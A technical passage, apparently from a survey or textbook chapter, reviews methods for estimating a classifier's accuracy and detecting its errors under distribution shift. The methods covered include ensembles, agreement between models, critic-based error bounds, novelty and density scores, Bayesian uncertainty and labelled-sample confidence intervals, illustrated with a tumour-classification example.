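A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. Its output is the average of their probabilities. Suppose each of five networks assigns 95% to either "tumour" or "normal" and 5% to the other. If all five assign 95% to "tumour", the ensemble does too. If three assign 95% to "tumour" and two assign 95% to "normal", the ensemble's probability for "tumour" is (3 × 95% + 2 × 5%) / 5 = 59%.

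An ensemble that averages its members' predictions is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is equally confident when they all prefer the same class. Averaging therefore lowers confidence only where members prefer different classes, which helps to explain why ensembles were the best calibrated under image shift in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison. But if five networks each mistake a dark stain for a tumour with 95% confidence, the ensemble is also 95% confident.

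An average confidence of 59% can also arise because the image is ambiguous and every member gives it 59%. More training data would not help with such an image. A split among confident members can produce the same average, but it suggests epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce.

### Disagreement between two training runs

Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal (2020) reported that two networks trained on separate samples disagree on new data about as often as each is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that this nearly holds even when the networks are trained on identical data. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images.

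These networks shared many errors. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on at least 44.7% of the images. With two classes, disagreement equals error only if the models share exactly half their errors, so the near-equality of the two rates needs an explanation.

Jiang and colleagues use calibration to explain why the disagreement between two runs of a network can match their error. If the same network is trained many times, the ensemble's confidence in a class is the share of runs that predict it. If the ensemble is calibrated, 70% of the images that 70% of runs label "tumour" really show tumours. On these images, a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, and two randomly chosen runs disagree with the same probability. The true labels have the same mix as another run's predictions, so on average a run differs from another run as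 often as it differs from the truth.

The argument works at every confidence level, so a calibrated ensemble's expected disagreement equals its expected error. The theorem holds for any model and any shift, provided the ensemble is calibrated on the target data. It concerns averages over many runs, and Jiang and colleagues could not fully explain why a single pair of networks usually comes so close to that average.

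Kirsch and Gal (2022) showed in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the expected disagreement is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities. In the example, the ensemble gives the two classes 70% and 30%. If those probabilities are correct, answers drawn at random from them should be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time and wrong 42% of the time. Disagreement between training runs is therefore a form of confidence, and it can mislead when a shift breaks the ensemble's calibration. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking for this would require target labels.

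Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration was worse than on CIFAR-10, and on both datasets it got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest where a warning is most needed. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which is useful, but the theorem does not explain why.

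Tests on shifted data gave mixed results. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others, using the same seven classes throughout. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Garg and colleagues compared disagreement between two networks with average confidence after temperature scaling. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

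| Target data | Disagreement | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 5.7 | 12.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 17.9 | 2.4 |
| Digits from other collections | 24.4 | 14.8 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 23.2 | 26.3 |

The Amazon result may come from ambiguous labels. Suppose that 60% of reviews with a certain wording have five stars and 40% have four. Two good classifiers will both predict five stars every time, so they never disagree, but they are wrong on 40% of these reviews. Their softmax confidence could correctly be 60%, but comparing only their predictions discards that information. Both classifiers also started from the same pretrained language model, so they may share other errors. Repeated answers from a single language model can similarly agree and still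 be wrong.

### Fitting a line through many models

Labelled source data show how often models agree when they are right and when they are wrong, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses this information to correct for shared errors. It builds on a finding by Miller and colleagues that, across many models, target accuracy often follows a straight line when plotted against source accuracy. Fitting that line requires target labels, but Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks, which can be computed without labels, often follows nearly the same line.

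To fit the line, one takes every pair of models and computes how often they agree on the source data and on the target data. The probit function then converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from its centre. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which spreads out values near 100% and makes the relation straighter. Ordinary regression gives the slope a and the intercept b in

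probit(target agreement) = a × probit(source agreement) + b.

The same formula estimates a model's target accuracy when source accuracy replaces source agreement. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial snow, a was 0.766 and b was −0.266. A model with 95% source accuracy has a probit value of 1.645, so the formula gives 0.994, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 84.0%. The line fitted to the models' actual accuracies gives 83.3%.

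A second version, ALine-D, makes more use of each model's agreement with the others. For each pair of models, it subtracts their agreement on the source data from their accuracy on the same data, multiplies the difference by a, and adds the result to their agreement on the target, all on the probit scale. Combining the results for all pairs gives an accuracy estimate for each model. The method can therefore work even when the models share many errors, provided that the relation between accuracy and agreement also holds on the target.

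Baek and colleagues also propose a check that needs no target labels. If the agreement points lie close to a straight line, accuracy should follow a line too, but if they are widely scattered, the estimate is unreliable. The table gives R² for the agreement line and the average error, in percentage points, of three estimates.

| Target data | R² | ALine-D | ATC | Uncorrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
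| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The check correctly predicted larger errors on the tissue and wildlife images. ALine-D still did better than ATC on both, but average confidence did slightly better than ALine-D on the wildlife images, with an error of 4.5 points.

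The agreement line can fit well and still give an inaccurate estimate of accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, it fitted almost perfectly but was steeper than the accuracy line. For a model with 95% source accuracy, the two lines give 87.6% and 83.5%. The check also cannot detect a change in what the labels mean, because such a change affects accuracy but not the models' answers.

The line for agreement matched the line for accuracy only in neural networks. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, agreement sometimes followed a line, but with a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line. Nobody has fully explained why neural networks behave differently, so it is hard to predict when the match will fail.

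The main experiments used at least 150 models for most datasets, but a developer can instead save copies of one network at different stages of training. The line was still useful with these closely related copies, although its estimates were somewhat worse than with independently trained models. The average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

### A critic trained to disagree

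One can train a model to disagree instead of relying on models that happen to differ. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the original on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. If a simple critic can do both, the source data do not rule out the original being wrong on much of the target.

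The disagreement discrepancy is the disagreement on the target minus the disagreement on the source. If we could use the true labels as the critic, this difference would be exactly the increase in error caused by the shift. We do not know the target labels, so the method looks for a critic with as large a discrepancy as possible. With probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + (target disagreement − source disagreement) + √((n_S + 4n_T) × log(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T)),

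where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples. The last term allows for sampling error.

Suppose the original classifier has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source images and 25% of target images. With 10,000 images from each and δ = 1%, the sampling term is 3.4 points. The target error is then at most 5 + (25 − 2) + 3.4 = 31.4%. With only 68 target images, as in some of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the sampling term would be about 19 points.

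The bound assumes that the true labels' discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. This is plausible because the critic is trained to be as unfavourable to the classifier as possible, while the true labels are not chosen for that purpose. It is still a substantial assumption because, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out, it is equivalent to the bound itself apart from sampling error.

An upper bound on target error can hold across several kinds of shift even when no single estimate is right for all of them. The earlier classifier, with input values a and b, had a source error of 25%, and the share of a rose from 65% in the source to 80% in the target. The critic with the largest discrepancy disagrees with the classifier on a and agrees on b, which gives a discrepancy of 15 points. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is the source error plus this discrepancy, or 40%. The true target error is 27.5%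 under covariate shift and 16% under label shift, both within the bound. Under concept shift the error could reach 100%, and the bound would fail.

Rosenfeld and Garg compared the bound with several estimators on eleven image datasets. They used critics that were linear functions of either the original network's internal features or its logits. Coverage is the share of shifts where the true error did not exceed the predicted error.

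| Method | Average error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| DoC | 10.5 points | 17% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
| COT | 6.9 points | 26% |
| Critic using features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using logits | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic using logits, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% |

An estimator that was too high as often as too low would have about 50% coverage. ATC overestimated accuracy on 70% of the shifts, and overestimates tended to be larger where accuracy was lower. Rosenfeld and Garg added safety margins to the estimators, chosen using other datasets. On the held-out dataset, coverage fell short of the intended level, and the average error was larger than the critic's.

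The critic is used to look for errors that ordinary models might share, but its only input is the original network's features or logits. If these make tumours from a new hospital look like normal tissue from the old one, a critic that agrees with the original on the normal tissue must also agree on the tumours. Domain-adversarial training makes this more likely because it trains the network to make source and target features hard to tell apart. For networks trained this way, the logit critic's coverage fell to 75%.

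### Less pessimistic and better-trained critics

The bound is often much too pessimistic. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) traces part of the problem to inputs that are common in both source and target. Training pushes the critic to agree with the model on these inputs when they come from the source and to disagree when they come from the target. This conflict makes training unstable and can make the critic disagree more than necessary.

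Their method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD), trains another small classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. An input that clearly comes from the target counts fully towards the critic's reward for disagreeing, while one that could have come from the source counts less. In a repeat of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests that used logits and left out domain-adversarial training, ODD reduced the average error from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%.

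The improvement also assumes that the classifier makes no more errors on the target than on the source within the region of overlap. This assumption can fail, as in the example of the younger and older patients. Both hospitals have patients of both ages, so all the images may lie in the overlap, yet the classifier's error is 9 points higher at the second hospital. In its strict form, ODD would allow for no increase in error. In practice it only reduces the weight of overlapping inputs, so the critic can still disagree with the classifier on some of them. Mishra and Liu suspect that overestimating the overlap caused some of the invalid bounds.

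The bound can also fail when training does not find the best critic. Disagreement is a yes-or-no quantity, which gradient-based training cannot optimise directly, so researchers use a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025) that earlier losses, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and a critic that can represent any function.

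The problem arises for inputs that are only slightly more common in the target than in the source. Disagreeing on them would increase the discrepancy, but the loss rewards agreement. With ten classes, this happens with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss when an input is between 56% and 100% as common in the source as in the target. The critic then underestimates the discrepancy, so the bound looks tighter but may be false. The problem disappears with two classes, such as "tumour" and "normal".

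Marchant and colleagues' replacement loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the original classifier's answer. Minimizing it lowers that probability without specifying how the critic should divide the rest among the other classes. The new loss produced the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. It also made the bounds more reliable, but when the permitted failure rate δ was small, they still failed more often than that. Better training therefore does not remove the need for the assumption about the true labels.

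The new loss also improved a test for harmful shift, which checks whether a critic can disagree unusually often on new data. Marchant and colleagues tried the loss on heart disease records with five levels of severity, where it raised the AUROC for detecting a harmful shift from 82.1% to 90.8% with only ten target patients.

### Checking against a foundation model

Another way to reduce shared errors is to compare a classifier with a model that learned from different data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) proposes Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), which uses CLIP or a similar model, SigLIP, as the reference.

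CLIP's raw scores are nearly equal for all classes, so FRAP first fits a temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's on the target images. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, with more weight on the more confident model. If the classifier gives "tumour" 90% and CLIP gives "normal" 70%, the weights are 0.9/1.6 = 56% and 0.7/1.6 = 44%, so the combined probability of "tumour" is about 64%.

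FRAP scores the classifier by multiplying its probability for each class by the combined probability for that class and adding the results. Here the score is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.61. If CLIP had instead given "tumour" 70%, the score would have been 0.75. FRAP then uses a fitted threshold to turn the scores into an accuracy estimate, as ATC does.

Over 18 groups of target data, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for COTT (the thresholded version of COT) and 14.9 for disagreement between two training runs. It was the best method on six of the 18 groups. On new CIFAR-10 photographs, its error was 2.1 points, compared with 7.0 for the best competing method. FRAP did worse on digits, with an error of 12.4 points compared with 2.0 for DoC.

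CLIP's knowledge of the images reduces the error by only about 1.6 points on average. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's probabilities with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC's 8.5. The combined probabilities include the classifier's own, so the score still reflects the classifier's confidence when the reference is random. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an average error of 10.3 points, so CLIP alone is a poor substitute for labels.

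The calibration step does not always help. With a fixed temperature of 0.01, SigLIP gave an average error of 5.7 points, the lowest of any version, but with the fitted temperature it gave 7.3. Fitting the temperature makes the reference's confidence resemble the classifier's, which may already be too high under shift.

Different training data make shared errors less likely but do not rule them out. If CLIP and the classifier make the same mistake with high confidence, FRAP's score stays high. If CLIP performs poorly on the subject, its disagreement is weak evidence that the classifier is wrong. None of FRAP's tests used medical images, and in Koyun's breast tissue test CLIP was the worst of eight models at telling the classes apart. A hospital would need a reference model that has proved accurate on similar tissue, but a model trained on similar slides may share the classifier's errors.

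## Measures of novelty and what they say about error

A novelty score is a number that rises as an input becomes less like a classifier's training data. It is based on the input rather than the classifier's answer, and a hospital can compute it for its own images without labelling them. But the classifier may still be right about an unfamiliar image.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
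|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a dog, classified as "dog" | An ordinary-looking scan from a group of patients whose training scans had wrong labels |
| Unfamiliar input | A dog photographed from below in red light, still classified as "dog" | A house number, classified as "dog" |

Novelty scores are designed to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so they can miss errors on familiar inputs and flag correct answers on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a hospital has 900 familiar images, of which the classifier gets 5% wrong, and 100 unfamiliar ones, of which it gets 30% wrong. A perfect novelty detector would flag exactly the 100 unfamiliar images. Withholding the classifier's answers on those images would prevent 30 of the 75 errors but also discard 70 correct answers. The detector's AUROC would be 100% for identifying unfamiliar images but only 66% for identifying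 errors.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs also detects errors when those inputs belong to none of the classifier's classes, because every answer is then wrong. The two tasks differ under covariate shift, where a good classifier may still label unfamiliar inputs correctly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that developers usually want a classifier to keep working on another hospital's images, not just to flag them as different. Developers design networks to give the same output when an image is shifted or slightly altered, which also makes such changes harder to detect from the output.

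Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can cause errors. In one experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues, training with Outlier Exposure made a CIFAR-10 network better at detecting most kinds of new class, but lowered its accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of the classes it had been trained on.

Tests of novelty detection can also penalize a detector for accepting unfamiliar inputs that the model judges correctly. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set a threshold on its uncertainty that 95% of familiar sentence pairs passed, and over 95% of the pairs from another collection, SNLI, passed too. They treat this as a failure to detect unfamiliar text. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have judged many of those pairs correctly.

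### Distance in feature space

Many novelty scores use the feature vector z that a network's earlier layers pass to its last layer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the training data vary in each direction. For each class c, one computes the average feature vector μ_c of the training images. One also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. The score is

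novelty of z = smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. An image 4 units from the nearest class average in the first feature scores (4/1)² = 16. An image 4 units away in the second feature scores (4/5)² = 0.64, because differences of that size are common in the training data.

The original method also combined the scores from several layers and altered each image slightly before scoring it. A later version, Mahalanobis++, first rescales every feature vector to the same length. According to *MahaVar* (2026), this brings the features closer to the bell curves that the method assumes.

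A distance between features can reveal only the differences that the earlier layers preserve, and Pearce and colleagues had already found that familiar and unfamiliar images can have nearly the same features. For example, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

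Even when the features preserve a difference, it may be hard to detect among many irrelevant features. Li, Lu and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative directions in feature space, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so developers cannot choose them without knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like.

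Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a detector on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, so its performance roughly indicates the best result any score based on those features could achieve. With features from DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on images from the internet, the detector still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of new classes.

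Distance-aware networks are designed to keep different inputs from ending up with the same features, typically by limiting how much each layer can shrink or stretch the difference between two inputs. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) groups such methods with the Mahalanobis distance, as aimed more at unfamiliar inputs than at wrong answers. A network that preserves distance can still be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. A change in brightness can move an image far from the original without affecting its correct label, while a small change in texture may be the difference between healthy tissue and a tumour.

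### Density models

A density model learns how likely each possible input is under the training distribution, without using class labels. One could refuse to classify any input to which the model assigns a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a density model, on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers.

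Fewer bits per pixel value mean a higher density. The CIFAR-10 training images averaged 3.39 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so a difference of one bit per value means that a typical house number had a density about 2^3,000 times as high as a typical training image. Two other kinds of density model also gave house numbers the higher density, and averaging five Glow models did not correct this. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give the CIFAR-10 images the higher density.

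Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to differences in how much pixel values vary. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. A bell curve is densest at its centre, so data with the same average but a smaller spread have a higher average density than the data the curve was fitted to. In line with this explanation, making images greyer raised their density, and images of a single uniform colour had the highest density. A new scanner with lower contrast could therefore produce images that score as more familiar under a density model but are harder to classify.

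One response is to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests whether a small group of inputs has a typical density for the training distribution. This catches the house numbers if their density is far above normal. But a Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs a density so close to that of new faces that the test could not reliably reject the photographs.

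A more accurate density model does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input comes from another distribution depends on how likely the input is under that distribution relative to the source distribution, and a density model estimates only the likelihood under the source. Li, Lu and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to the features of ImageNet photographs, then deliberately worsened the fit by ignoring correlations between features. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

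### Bayesian uncertainty in the last layer

Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, though many other settings may fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian method gives each setting a probability and averages their predictions. If the predictions agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, the averaged confidence should fall as inputs become more novel.

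In ordinary ReLU networks, confidence approaches 100% far from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that averaging over the last layer's weights alone can prevent this. The method, a Laplace approximation, can be added to a network after training. It places a bell curve around the trained weights, narrow in directions where changing the weights would make the fit to the data much worse and wide where it would make little difference.

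With two classes, uncertain weights give the difference between the logits a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the averaged confidence is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−|m| / √(1 + πs²/8))).

The square root acts like a temperature that varies by input. It lowers confidence where the weights are uncertain but never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

If we multiply an input by a growing number α, both m and s eventually grow in proportion to α. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant, and so does the confidence. The table shows the case where the mean is 0.5α.

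| α | No uncertainty | Deviation of 0.25α | Deviation of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 65.1% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 93.6% | 68.7% |
| 40 | above 99.99% | 95.9% | 68.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 96.1% | 69.0% |

Far from the data, almost every setting of the weights gives one class a probability near 1, so the average probability of the winning class is close to the share of settings that predict it. In an exact calculation, the limits would be these shares, 97.7% and 69.1%.

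Whether a Bayesian neural network avoids overconfidence depends partly on its prior variance, which describes how widely the weights might range before any data are seen. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a larger prior variance lowers confidence, but it does so on familiar inputs too and can make the network underconfident there. Developers can tune the prior variance on familiar data, but they cannot learn from those data how confident the network should be on unfamiliar inputs.

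More training data can also weaken the effect. If extra data reduced the deviation in the example to 0.1α, confidence would level off at 99.97%. Li, Lu and colleagues saw this when they trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the layer became worse at detecting other classes and approached the performance of an ordinary last layer. Extra images of dogs and trucks determine the boundary between those two classes, but provide no information about where a picture of a ship should fall.

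Kristiadi and colleagues proposed a stronger remedy in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). It adds a source of uncertainty whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data. The standard deviation of the model's output then grows faster than its mean, and confidence in a two-class problem falls towards 50%. This guarantees low confidence at extreme distances, but offers little assurance for a new hospital's images, which are much closer to the training data.

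Ulmer and Cinà (2021) proved in *Know Your Limits* that, under mild conditions, other common uncertainty scores also approach a fixed value as one input feature of a ReLU network grows without limit. The result covers ensembles and several Bayesian approximations. If the fixed value is low, an extreme input can look more familiar than an ordinary one.

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained networks to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, then multiplied one randomly chosen measurement in the patients' records by up to 10,000. For most of the uncertainty scores, the AUROC for detecting the altered records fell well below 50% as the measurement became more extreme. They also left groups out of training, such as newborns and patients with epilepsy or kidney failure. The scores detected newborns as unfamiliar but almost no other group. The experiment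 tested only detection, so the predictions for these patients may still have been accurate.

### When Bayesian averaging increases error

Averaging predictions over many settings of a network's weights can change its answers as well as its confidence. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used a very computationally intensive sampling method that follows the Bayesian calculation closely. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a network with a single setting of the weights. But on the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single setting.

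Their explanation starts with the corner pixels in the standard images of handwritten digits. These pixels are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect during training. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which pushes these weights to zero. The Bayesian method instead samples them at random from the prior, because the training data contain no evidence about them. When noise brightens the corners of a test image, the random weights pass that noise on to the rest of the network.

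The same problem arises whenever some combination of inputs is constant in the training data. Fog and changes in brightness reduced one Bayesian digit classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90%. Izmailov and colleagues reduced the problem with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data do not vary.

These results do not apply to every method called Bayesian. Kristiadi and colleagues' last-layer formula leaves a two-class network's answers unchanged, and Izmailov and colleagues explain why many approximations that take less computation avoid the problem. The Bayesian network was also more accurate than a single network on new photographs of nine of the CIFAR-10 classes, though still well behind an ensemble. But the results show that a method can represent uncertainty more faithfully and still make more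 errors under shift.

### Which scores find the errors

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared how well several scores detect wrong answers: softmax confidence, the Mahalanobis distance, dropout-based uncertainty and scores from several methods that train a network to predict its own errors. The tests included corrupted images, new hospitals, new subtypes and new classes.

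Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Answers are released one at a time, starting with the most trusted, and the AURC is the average of the error rates among the released answers after each release. Suppose there are four answers and only the third is wrong. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is 14.6%. If the score had ranked the wrong answer last, the AURC would have been 6.3%.

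The table gives the AURC of softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance for Vision Transformers. In the last three rows, the test images include some from classes the network was not trained to recognize.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue from the training hospitals | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 7.1% | 17.0% |
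| Objects of new subtypes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with house numbers | 40.4% | 41.0% |

No method beat softmax confidence across all the tests. Novelty scores did best mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training images. On shifts that kept the same classes, such as the change of hospital, softmax confidence was clearly better. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports that other careful evaluations also rarely found an elaborate score that detected errors better, though on medical images no single score was best in every setting.

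Rounding may have made softmax confidence look worse in earlier comparisons. Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, which cannot distinguish a confidence extremely close to 100% from 100%. For Jaeger and colleagues' Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of the confidences and erased their order. Using 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

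These results weaken the case for replacing softmax confidence when the goal is to decide which answers to withhold. They do not support using average confidence to forecast accuracy, because AURC, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. Even the best available score may not be good enough. When the tissue came from a new hospital, the AURC of softmax confidence rose from 0.01% to 6.3%.

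Novelty may still be useful alongside confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that softmax confidence compresses the 768 features of a standard Vision Transformer into one number, so small changes in 767 directions have almost no effect on it. They searched those directions for information that could help predict errors. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved a novelty score's AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the score alone. The gain shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the score with softmax confidence, because confidence already contained most of the same information.

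Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class, then combines this distance with softmax confidence. The combination ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. But the gains were small where confidence already worked well. For two versions of the same network, AUROC rose by 0.42 points for the version whose confidence ranked errors less well and by 0.08 points for the other.

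A simpler option is to use two thresholds and release an answer only if the input is familiar enough and the confidence is high enough. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that this helped considerably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but only slightly when they were similar. Their measures are also calculated at the thresholds that work best on the test labels, which guarantees that two scores look at least as good as one. A hospital that has to set both thresholds in advance doesn't have that guarantee.

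### From novelty to an estimate of accuracy

Estimating accuracy from novelty requires knowing how often the classifier is wrong on unfamiliar inputs. It is always wrong on inputs from new classes, so for these one only needs to know what share of the inputs they make up. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar images and 40% of images from new classes. If it flags 8.5% of all images at a new site, then 10% of the site's images belong to new classes. If the classifier is 90% accurate on the known classes, its overall accuracy would be 81%.

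The 40% detection rate is the weak point because it depends on what the new classes look like. If the detector catches only 20% of the images from new classes at this site, the same 8.5% would mean that 23% of all images belong to those classes, and accuracy would be 69%. Detection rates vary widely. Li, Lu and colleagues found that uncertainty scores did about as well as chance at detecting striped textures, but better on other textures.

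When the classes stay the same, one could measure accuracy at each level of novelty on labelled source images, then use those figures to estimate accuracy on the target images.

| Novelty | Source accuracy | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96% | 70% | 30% |
| Medium | 88% | 25% | 40% |
| High | 70% | 5% | 30% |

Accuracy is 92.7% on the source, and the method estimates 85.0% on the target. The estimate is correct if images at the same level of novelty are equally hard in both. But if the highly novel target images come from a scanner with a brighter background, and the classifier gets 96% of them right, true accuracy on the target is 92.8%. If they instead show a new subtype of tumour, and the classifier gets only 40% of them right, true accuracy is 76.0%. The novelty scores, and therefore the estimate, could be the same in both cases.

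In practice, a high novelty score does not distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 network on several kinds of unfamiliar images, including ones altered to fool it. The Mahalanobis distance and other scores separated each kind from familiar images well, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. Even a classifier trained on these scores was much worse at identifying the kind of shift than the scores were at detecting a shift.

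Attempts to link distance directly to accuracy have had limited success. In Guillory and colleagues' tests, the Fréchet distance predicted accuracy well on corrupted images but not on natural variants of ImageNet. In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, Garcez and Weyde (2025) measured how far each set of class probabilities lies from the average for correct answers in the predicted class. They accept an answer only if its probabilities are closer to that average than those of any known wrong answer. This rejects every error in the data used to set the threshold, but that data, like the data they examined it on, came from standard digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Under a shift, new errors can fall closer to the average than any of the known ones, and the rule would then accept them.

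## Labelled samples, reweighting and statistical guarantees

The methods so far estimate accuracy from unlabelled target data, so each needs an assumption about the shift that those data cannot confirm. A hospital can avoid that assumption by labelling some of its own images. Labelling takes a specialist's time, so the hospital needs to know how many labels are enough and whether confidence scores or old labels can reduce that number.

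### What a random sample buys

Suppose a pathologist labels n randomly chosen images from the new hospital, and the classifier is right on a share p of them. The usual 95% interval for its accuracy on all the hospital's images is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If we drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The table gives the interval's width when the classifier is right on 80% of the sample.

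| Labelled images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 400 | ±3.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 points |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. The interval holds under covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or any mixture of them, because it uses only target images and their labels. It requires correct labels and a sample that represents current use.

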